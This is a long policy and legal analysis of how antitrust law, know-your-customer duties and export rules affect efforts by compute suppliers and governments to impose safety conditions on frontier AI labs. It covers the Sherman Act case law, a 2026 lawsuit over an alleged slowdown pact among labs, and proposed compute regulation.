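Most of the American law comes from two sections of the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing a justification. Section 2 prohibits monopolisation,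 which a company can commit on its own. The company must have monopoly power and must have gained or kept it by excluding rivals, rather than through a better product, good management or luck.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. In the hypothetical missed evaluation, a lab lost $2.0 billion when its supplier wrongly terminated its contract. If the termination also broke antitrust law, the supplier could owe $6 billion. When several companies break the law together, each is liable for the whole amount.

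### A supplier acting alone

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a soap maker had refused to sell to dealers who cut its prices. The Supreme Court held that a company that does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly may choose its customers, and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. If Nvidia announced that it would take no orders from labs without a frontier safety framework, and then simply turned those labs away, there would be no agreement for section 1 to cover. Announcing the terms in advance also makes a supplier's power less arbitrary.

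But most safety conditions fall outside *Colgate*, because they are contract terms and a contract is an agreement. In *Parke, Davis* (1960), the Court found an unlawful combination because a drug maker had gone beyond announcing a policy. It had gotten wholesalers to help cut off discounters and obtained retailers' assurances that they would stop advertising discounts. Losing *Colgate*'s protection matters less today, since courts now judge agreements between a supplier and its customer under the rule of reason.

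Section 2 still applies to a dominant supplier acting alone. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that rival ordinary tickets even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because it had given up profitable sales without a convincing business reason. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court placed that decision at or near the outer limit of section 2. It rejected a claim that the telephone company Verizon had failed to share its network properly, noting that Verizon had never chosen to sell those services to rivals and didn't offer them to the public.

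A cloud supplier that cut off a lab would be closer to the ski company's position than to Verizon's. It sells compute to the public, has sold it to this lab at a profit, and would be turning away a customer willing to pay. If it were dominant and also developed competing models, its best defence would be a safety rule that it had written before the dispute and applied to its own developers. A rule written after the rival's models improved would carry almost no weight in court.

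Few compute suppliers have monopoly power, which courts rarely find in a company with less than half the market. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Rival Over Cloud-Computing Monopolization Claims* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed a case against Amazon Web Services because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged a "dangerous probability" that Amazon would gain such power. The plaintiff could amend its complaint, and a court might define a narrower market for AI compute. Still, if a claim against one of the biggest cloud companies fails before trial, a similar claim against a neocloud has little chance.

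Leverage over one customer is different from monopoly power. SpaceX's leverage over Anthropic may peak in the spring of 2027, but courts usually judge monopoly power by the alternatives that buyers in general have, not by how heavily one buyer has committed itself to a seller.

Nvidia has the most reason to worry about section 2. It designs most of the chips that labs use, and Felstead cites reports from 2024 that the Justice Department was investigating it. In its defence, Nvidia has less to gain than Google or SpaceX from weakening a frontier lab, because its main business is selling chips to all of them. But it also owns stakes in some of its customers, and a lab that it cut off could point to its stake in a competitor.

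### Terms agreed between a supplier and a lab

Lawyers call an agreement between a supplier and its customer vertical, and an agreement between competitors horizontal. Under the rule of reason, a challenger to a vertical term must first show that it substantially harms competition in some market. The supplier can then offer a justification that concerns competition, such as better quality, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive term would achieve the same thing. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court said that a vertical restraint usually can't harm competition unless the company imposing it has market power, so the challenger has to define the market and show that power.

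Most safety conditions should easily comply with competition law. A clause requiring 20 days of access for an independent evaluator may delay a lab's release, but OpenAI, Google and others would still compete with it, and harm to one competitor isn't enough to break the law. The same reasoning applies to clauses that require a lab to publish a safety framework or protect its model weights.

A halting clause is riskier, especially when the supplier is a rival. Suppose SpaceX got Anthropic to promise to stop training at a stated capability. A plaintiff would call this an agreement between two competitors to limit output, which is illegal per se. SpaceX would defend it as a term of supply, and courts usually treat the terms of a genuine supply contract as vertical even if the parties also compete. That defense gets weaker the further the term reaches beyond the supplier's own product. SpaceX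 could more safely forbid certain training runs on its own chips than on every chip Anthropic uses, but the narrower clause may not work because Anthropic could move the run to another supplier.

ChatGPT subscribers have already sued a compute supplier over its control of a competing lab. *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a complaint filed by the law firm Bathaee Dunne for eleven plaintiffs, alleges that Microsoft made OpenAI buy all its compute from Azure and then kept that compute scarce. This allegedly made ChatGPT more expensive, slower and less capable while Microsoft prepared its own Copilot products. The main evidence of harm is that OpenAI cut its prices for developers by 80 percent after Microsoft let it buy compute from Google in June 2025. The plaintiffs call this a natural experiment, but AI prices were falling across the industry, so the timing of one price cut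 is weak evidence of its cause.

Microsoft's reply shows how a supplier would defend a safety condition. *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (Miller, 2026) reports that at a hearing in April the company called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative. Microsoft also argued that OpenAI alone sets subscription prices, that the agreement concerned cloud services while the alleged harm was in consumer AI, and that the agreement was "not a horizontal per se illegal agreement", according to TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'*. In September 2026 the judge refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

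The dismissal is encouraging for suppliers, but it doesn't give them a general right to restrict a rival's compute. Microsoft's arguments about indirect injury would be much weaker if the lab itself were the plaintiff. But a safety condition should be easier to defend than exclusivity, because it leaves the lab free to buy compute elsewhere.

### Suppliers acting together

If suppliers agreed not to serve any lab that refuses the condition, they would have far more leverage than one supplier has alone. But their agreement would be a group boycott, which carries by far the greatest legal risk for suppliers.

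In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), makers of original dress designs agreed not to sell to shops that also stocked copies. They defended the boycott as a way to protect their trade from wrongful copying. The Supreme Court held that they could not use a boycott to suppress copying, even if the copying was unlawful. It objected that the guild wrote its own rules, ran its own tribunals and punished offenders, like a private government. A committee of cloud companies that decided which labs were safe enough to supply would invite the same criticism.

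*Radiant Burners* (1961) is even closer to the compute proposal. A trade association tested gas heaters and gave its seal of approval to those it considered safe and efficient. Its members included gas utilities, which allegedly refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. One manufacturer claimed that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se violation. The case is a warning to suppliers that agree to withhold an essential input from anyone who fails a private safety test, although the Court ruled only on the complaint and did not decide whether the tests were objective.

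The law has since become less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se, reserving that treatment for boycotts likely to harm competition, typically because the group has market power or controls something a business needs to compete. If a few small neoclouds refused to serve a lab, a court might therefore assess the refusal in full under the rule of reason.

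Anthropic would find it hard to resist a joint refusal by its four main cloud suppliers, but that refusal would also meet the Court's description of a dangerous boycott, because together they control something Anthropic needs and all four develop competing models. A boycott by suppliers without models would look less suspicious, but most of the largest suppliers develop their own.

#### Common standards

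Suppliers can cooperate on a standard with less risk if each remains free to decide whether to use it. The Supreme Court explained the limits of such cooperation in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association was considering whether to permit plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, in its electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 to 390. The Court held the leading steel company liable, even though many governments adopt the code as law. But it accepted that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

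A body that set evaluation standards for frontier labs would therefore need balanced voting among labs, suppliers, evaluators and outside experts. It should publish its reasons and let a lab meet the standard in more than one way. It should not decide who gets compute. Under the reactor vendors' principles, each vendor likewise made its own decisions about customers.

Suppliers can also end up with similar terms without agreeing on anything. Copying a rival's published contract is legal, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone doesn't establish a conspiracy. However, courts become suspicious when a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. The first supplier to adopt a strict condition risks losing labs to the others, so a judge may suspect an agreement if four suppliers adopt one in the same month. Each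 supplier should have its own recorded reason for the condition, such as fear of liability or concern that a lab's AI agents might launch attacks from the supplier's data centres.

Two proposals that are legally safe for one supplier become risky when suppliers adopt them jointly. The first is a 0.1 percent charge on frontier labs' bills to pay evaluators. If suppliers agreed to add the same charge, they would be fixing part of their price, which is illegal per se however good the cause. The second is discussing unsafe customers at meetings such as those planned under the September accord. Google, xAI and Nvidia can use those meetings to discuss how to test a model, but they should leave the room if someone proposes cutting off a lab.

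### Labs bound through a shared supplier

Labs could also use a supplier to bind one another. Each would sign a contract with, say, Nvidia, and all the contracts would require a pause under the same conditions. On paper, these would all be vertical agreements, between a supplier and its customers. Lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spokes. If the labs have also agreed with each other, courts treat that horizontal agreement, known as the rim, like any other agreement among competitors.

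In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, from limited circumstantial evidence. Two affiliated cinema chains in Texas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight. The chains demanded that the distributors make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for later showings of certain films and stop including those films in double bills. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the demand with one another. But the Court found it sufficient that each knew the others had received it, each would have risked losing business by complying alone, and they went along with it.

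A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000). The retailer had persuaded toy makers to restrict sales to discount warehouse clubs, and some makers agreed only after hearing that their competitors would do the same. Frontier labs unwilling to slow down alone would want the same assurance. A shared supplier could pass it from lab to lab, but that would create the agreement among competitors that forms the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

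*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines an arrangement, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, that relies on an auditor instead of a supplier. A lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. Felstead sees little antitrust concern if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, but a formal agreement among the labs risks per se condemnation as a limit on output. A version in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend than a formal agreement among labs, but still risky because one lab's failed test can stop another lab's work.

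A supplier can avoid that problem by making each lab's supply depend only on that lab's own conduct. If Anthropic fails a test, its supplier may suspend Anthropic's research clusters but should do nothing to OpenAI's. The supplier can offer every lab the same published terms, as ordinary businesses often do. It shouldn't promise one lab that another will sign, delay the terms until enough labs accept, or let one lab enforce another's contract. An evaluator that works for several labs also has to keep each lab's plans from the others, because the labs could otherwise coordinate through it.

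These limits remove much of the appeal of a coordinated pause, because a lab that stopped under its own contract would have no assurance that its competitors would stop too. Felstead points out the same conflict in agreements between labs, where the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

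### Whether safety is a defence

Companies accused of an illegal agreement may not be able to defend it in American courts by arguing that they were trying to prevent a disaster. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), about an ethics rule that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so a court can't consider an argument that competition itself is harmful. Under this reasoning, the defence fails even when the rule of reason applies, because that test weighs effects on competition but not other public benefits.

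A careful supplier may never need a safety defence, because a challenge to a vertical condition fails unless the condition substantially harms competition. The safety justification is decisive mainly in cases about boycotts and pauses, where harm to competition is easier to show.

Some conditions can also be defended on the ground that they help competition. A hospital choosing an AI model can't easily test whether the model resists attack, so credible evaluations help it compare products and give labs a reason to compete on safety. This fits the Court's approval of honest standards in *Allied Tube*. The argument is much stronger for independent evaluation than for a halt, because a halt gives customers fewer products to compare.

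Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because frontier AI's dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. A client can in principle pay more for a careful engineer, but the public can't pay a lab to be careful. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the society's argument. The remaining difference is one of scale, and no court has decided whether that is enough.

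Lower courts have occasionally been more open to arguments about social benefits. In 1993 an appeals court told a trial judge to consider such benefits more fully before condemning an agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities to coordinate financial aid. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court repeated that restraints on competition don't get special treatment for serving important social aims. A supplier's lawyer should therefore plan to win without the safety defence.

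### European law

European Union law covers the same ground in Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, with fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 101 prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than is indispensable and leave enough competition. A safety agreement might be easier to defend under this exemption than under the Sherman Act, though the companies must prove all four points. A separate regulation exempts most supplier-customer agreements if neither side has more than 30 percent of its market, which would cover many neoclouds but probably not Nvidia. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and is stricter than section 2 of the Sherman Act on refusals to supply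 existing customers. In *Hilti* (1991), a dominant maker of nail guns had restricted supply to customers who might use other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. The court replied that it is not a dominant company's job to remove products it considers dangerous on its own initiative, when there are laws on product safety and authorities to enforce them. Hilti had not complained to those authorities. A dominant chip supplier in Europe would therefore be wise to take its evidence to a regulator first, and it would have a stronger case for acting alone where no authority has power over the danger.

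### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Competition law became an urgent question in 2026 as labs began to discuss slowing down together. By June, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had written that the company expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and Dario Amodei published an essay on the subject on 12 September. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

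Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want treble damages and an injunction.

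The plaintiffs' complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs don't dispute that the safety concerns are genuine. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Such an objection would be hard to sustain, because American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together.

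By 3 October the court had not certified a class, the step that would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Saying "we would slow down if others did" is an invitation, and the weeks of joint work might have concerned testing methods rather than pace. Under *Interstate Circuit*, a court can infer an agreement from an invitation and the responses to it, but only if the companies then did what the invitation proposed. Subscribers also have to show that they lost something, which means showing that the models would have improved faster without an agreement.

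The companies meanwhile asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned in September whether companies were sincere in asking for safety regulation while also seeking exemptions.

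The complaint that a slowdown would protect the leading labs from competition is serious only if those labs can also slow everyone else. If they slowed down alone, smaller competitors would catch up. An exemption from competition law that let labs and compute suppliers coordinate would give the leaders power over their competitors' pace, because labs and suppliers could together deny chips to a newcomer that refused to join. Supplier terms are therefore the part of a slowdown scheme that most needs an outside check.

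#### What suppliers can learn from it

*Buist* concerns an alleged agreement among labs. A condition that one supplier sets for one lab is legally much safer than such an agreement. But Google and SpaceX, both defendants in the case, also sell compute to Anthropic. If both put the same halting clause into Anthropic's contracts this winter, the plaintiffs could argue that the clauses serve to enforce the alleged slowdown.

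A supplier may publicly announce what it will require from its own customers. It should avoid adding that it will do so if other cloud companies follow, because that sounds like an offer to coordinate. When Jensen Huang said that Nvidia would cut off an irresponsible developer, he spoke only about Nvidia's own decision and did not invite AMD to do the same.

The case also shows that asking about the law can create evidence. That is no reason for a supplier to avoid legal advice, which is normally confidential, but it does suggest asking the authorities before starting a joint project and waiting for their answer.

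### Ways to reduce the risk

Suppliers can choose among several forms of protection, which differ mostly in whom they bind.

| Route | What the supplier gets | Who could still sue | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting alone | no agreement with other suppliers to attack | the lab, its customers or the authorities, mostly under the rule of reason or section 2 | the lab may go elsewhere |
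| Open standards body | a common standard, judged under the rule of reason if the procedure is fair | anyone who says members rigged it | slow, and members must not enforce it by boycott |
| Business review letter | the Justice Department's view of one specific plan | states, private plaintiffs, foreign authorities | companies must disclose the plan first |
| New agency guidance | a general account of how federal agencies would judge such plans | states, private plaintiffs, foreign authorities | later officials can withdraw it |
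| Statutory exemption | immunity within the terms Congress sets | foreign authorities, and anyone harmed by conduct outside those terms | Congress has to pass it |

A supplier can act alone now, and this suits the undemanding conditions that one supplier can realistically obtain anyway. Open standards have the advantage that outsiders help write the requirements. Under American law, a standards body that notifies the authorities faces only single damages instead of treble, but this protection does not extend to the companies that take part in it.

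A business review letter suits a specific joint plan, such as several suppliers using the same pool of evaluators. In the letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Letters can take months, though during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 the agencies promised answers on urgent health projects within seven days. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers this route more onerous than general guidance but suggests the department could encourage labs to apply. A letter wouldn't have stopped the private plaintiffs in *Buist* from suing, but it would have made it harder for them to portray the companies as knowingly breaking the law.

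The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Felstead would like new guidelines to say when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of condemned per se. Suppliers that want common terms need similar guidance on whether they may jointly adopt an evaluation standard if each decides separately what to do about a lab that fails it.

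Congress could go further. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts already judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason and limit damages to actual losses, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions tied to specific safety triggers, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also cites as a precedent the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, in which Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption would help evaluators and suppliers share warnings about a dangerous model, but it wouldn't let them cut off the lab that made it.

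The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be useful. The Chamber quotes only seven answers, so the report is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

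One respondent recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to any approach that asks agencies to weigh safety benefits against lost competition, because agencies lack the authority and expertise to do so and *Professional Engineers* may forbid it. A third thought a standards organisation could handle safety within existing law. A fourth concluded that the major developers' incentives can't be trusted and that it would be better to regulate in advance.

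The experts' objections to an exemption are strongest where suppliers are involved. A law that let the main suppliers jointly refuse a lab would remove that lab's protection against its own rivals, and Congress would need to require independent evaluation, equal terms and a right of appeal to replace that protection. The administration is hostile to even a slowdown exemption, so suppliers shouldn't rely on getting one. A supplier that wants evaluators in its customers' labs next year can require them in its own contracts, let an open body set the common standard, and ask for a review letter before it shares anything more with its competitors.

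## Having the state require the condition

A state could set the conditions for supplying compute itself, as exporting states do for weapons, instead of leaving them to the seller. It would decide which safety requirements a frontier lab must meet, and suppliers would have to check that the lab meets them before providing large amounts of compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes an early suggestion of this kind by Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI start-up Inflection. He wanted the United States to limit sales of its most advanced chips to buyers that agree to minimum standards.

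A law would also outlast an executive's promise. In an October 2026 interview, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia would cut off an irresponsible developer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he had stepped down as chief executive by mid-November, and his statement doesn't bind his successor.

### Know-your-customer checks

Banks already screen customers on the state's behalf. American law requires them to identify each customer, find out who ultimately owns it, watch for suspicious activity and report it to the Treasury. Egan and Heim proposed similar know-your-customer duties for companies that provide compute, mainly cloud suppliers.

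The duties would apply only to customers whose computation reaches a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The government would revise the threshold regularly with industry's help. Suppliers could work out each customer's total from the chip-hours they bill, and would start the checks before a growing customer crossed the line. For each of these customers, the supplier would:

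- record the company's registration, address, directors and tax number, and identify anyone who controls it or owns at least 25 percent
- check those details against government registers
- ask what the compute is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets
- watch for changes, such as signs of training by a customer that had planned only to run a finished model
- keep records of whom it served and whom it refused

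The supplier would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. A profile might include being on a sanctions list, having close ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than leading models normally need. Such a large request might come from a respectable lab, so officials could also use the reports to anticipate a jump in capability.

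Egan and Heim pointed out that suppliers could use the same check to enforce safety rules. If the government made labs' voluntary commitments compulsory, suppliers could confirm that a customer followed safe-development and cybersecurity practices before giving it access.

The banks' experience suggests that such duties have little effect without enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers then began splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A lab could similarly divide a project among several cloud suppliers. To catch this, suppliers would have to share information about their customers. Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish antitrust guidance on such sharing.

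### The cloud rule and California's computing clusters

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower scheme. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so the companies would not have had to report on OpenAI or Anthropic.

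The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the AI reports were based on one that President Biden signed in October 2023. The department took comments until April 2024 but issued no final rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The rest of the proposal apparently never became final.

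California's legislature passed a broader version in August 2024 as part of SB 1047. The bill covered computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 16-bit precision. When a customer used enough compute to train one of the large models the bill regulated, the cluster's operator would have had to identify the customer, ask its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was training or running there.

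SB 1047 treated American and foreign customers alike, unlike the federal proposal. The shutdown duty would have given every large cloud supplier the technical means to enforce a safety condition, but the bill did not specify when a supplier should use them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires labs to have safety frameworks but places no duties on cluster operators.

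### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Commerce has since put a rule on cloud access into force, but for a different purpose. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, the department decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

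The department had tried smaller measures first. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave the department's know-your-customer guidance a new warning sign about companies that rent out computing infrastructure (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*), but the department never enforced the rule. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register set conditions for licensing certain chip exports to China. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

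The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre serving companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", because it depends on the customer's nationality, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

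Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from those countries. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. A data centre that takes on such a customer after its chips arrive also needs a licence. One that already had such customers when the Bureau published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

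The rule does not cover small customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, counted across any data centres that work together as one. Running at 40 percent of top speed for 90 days, they could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, or just over 2 percent of a 10^26 run. The threshold looks strict today, but if training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, in 2028 the same chips could match what took 10^26 operations in December 2025.

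A data centre that misses the February deadline and carries on without a licence faces "future export restrictions", which could leave a neocloud unable to buy American chips. The Bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The ordinary penalties for breaking export law also apply, including civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction and, for deliberate violations, up to 20 years in prison. Nvidia has warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

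These controls restrict who can use compute regardless of how safely they work, so a Chinese lab with excellent safety practices needs a licence and a reckless American lab does not. The rule also appears to leave out chips that never leave the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. But it requires suppliers to trace a customer's owners, keep checking after the chips arrive, and refuse customers who lack official approval, and a safety duty would need the same procedures.

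### Anthropic's proposal for regulating labs

A government could also regulate the labs directly, without involving suppliers. Anthropic proposed this in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The proposed rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. They address four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse.

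A lab would have to test its models, publish summaries of the results and regular risk reports, and protect its whole development environment from outsiders and its own staff. It would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and could impose fines that are tied to the lab's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations.

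The independent check is narrower than a full outside test because the evaluator would publish a review of the lab's own evaluations and risk reports, and the lab could still decide which tests to run. The lab would also choose its evaluator, an arrangement that produced lenient pollution audits in Gujarat. Still, this scheme is the only one of the five below that would now bind a lab to particular safety practices.

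| Scheme | Who faces the checks | Threshold | Does the scheme cover safety practices? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egan and Heim's proposal | large cloud customers | about 2 × 10^25 operations at first | only if the law made them compulsory | proposal |
| January 2024 cloud rule | foreign customers of American clouds | none for identity checks | no | apparently never final |
| SB 1047's cluster duties | customers with enough compute to train a regulated model | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | no, though other parts of the bill did | vetoed |
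| November 2026 rule | customers with headquarters or parents in embargoed countries or Macau | about 760 H100s | no | in force |
| Anthropic's proposal | the lab itself | 10^25 operations, plus revenue or spending | yes | proposal |

### What a duty on suppliers would add

If the law already binds a rich American lab, a regulator that can fine it a share of its revenue may not need its suppliers' help. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so a fine of 1 percent would cost it about $680 million. That is roughly what it would expect to lose if the chance of a three-month gap in SpaceX's compute rose by ten percentage points.

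Enforcement through suppliers is more useful where fines work badly. A foreign lab may have no American assets to seize but still rent American chips. A start-up close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a fine. A large training run hidden from the regulator will still appear in the supplier's billing records. A supplier can also refuse service before the run starts, whereas a fine usually comes after the harm.

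The simplest duty would forbid suppliers to provide compute above a threshold to any lab without a current safety certificate. The regulator, or an evaluator it approved, would issue the certificate, and the supplier would look it up in a public register. Britain enforces vehicle safety in a similar way. A driver can't tax an older car without a roadworthiness certificate, and the tax office relies on that certificate instead of inspecting the car itself.

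The certificate could confirm that the lab has a safety framework, has passed a security assessment, has engaged an evaluator and has completed every required test on its previous models. It can't depend on testing the new model, because the lab needs the compute before that model exists. A separate certificate could cover release. But a cloud supplier usually can't tell which model its chips are running, so the lab would have to declare the model and the evaluator would have to check the declaration.

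A duty that applied only to sales and rentals would not cover Google DeepMind and the developers of Grok, which use their own companies' data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that companies using their own compute might keep the same records as a supplier. A safety law would also have to forbid these companies to start a large training run without a certificate. Otherwise it would burden labs that rent and encourage them to buy their own compute.

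### Equal terms and less antitrust risk

A supplier that acts alone risks losing the lab to a less demanding competitor. A legal duty removes most of that risk within the country, because SpaceX couldn't take on a customer that Google had to refuse. SpaceX also wouldn't have to decide whether a rival such as Anthropic was safe.

A state requirement also sharply reduces the antitrust risk. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a city's rent ceilings were illegal price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the city had imposed the ceilings and the landlords who obeyed had not agreed on anything. Suppliers that each refused an uncertified lab because the law required it would be in much the same position. They would lose that protection if they jointly refused a certified lab, and it would be in doubt if the law let them decide together which tests were good enough.

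Legislation gives the public a say that it doesn't have in a chip company's terms, but some legal mandates bypass the legislature. Johnson reports that Commerce used a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose the November rule without prior notice or comment. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. According to the department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A supplier that published draft terms and invited objections before using them would have consulted more widely than Commerce did.

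### Delay and foreign suppliers

Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department took three more years to close that gap, even though it already had the legal power to do so. A safety duty covering American labs at home would probably need a new act of Congress.

Training keeps getting more efficient, so a fixed threshold could be badly out of date by the time the act passed. Congress should therefore set the purpose of the threshold and let an agency revise the number. Suppliers can move faster than Congress by putting a condition in their next contracts. They could agree in those contracts to accept an official certificate as meeting the condition once the law creates one, so that labs don't face two sets of checks.

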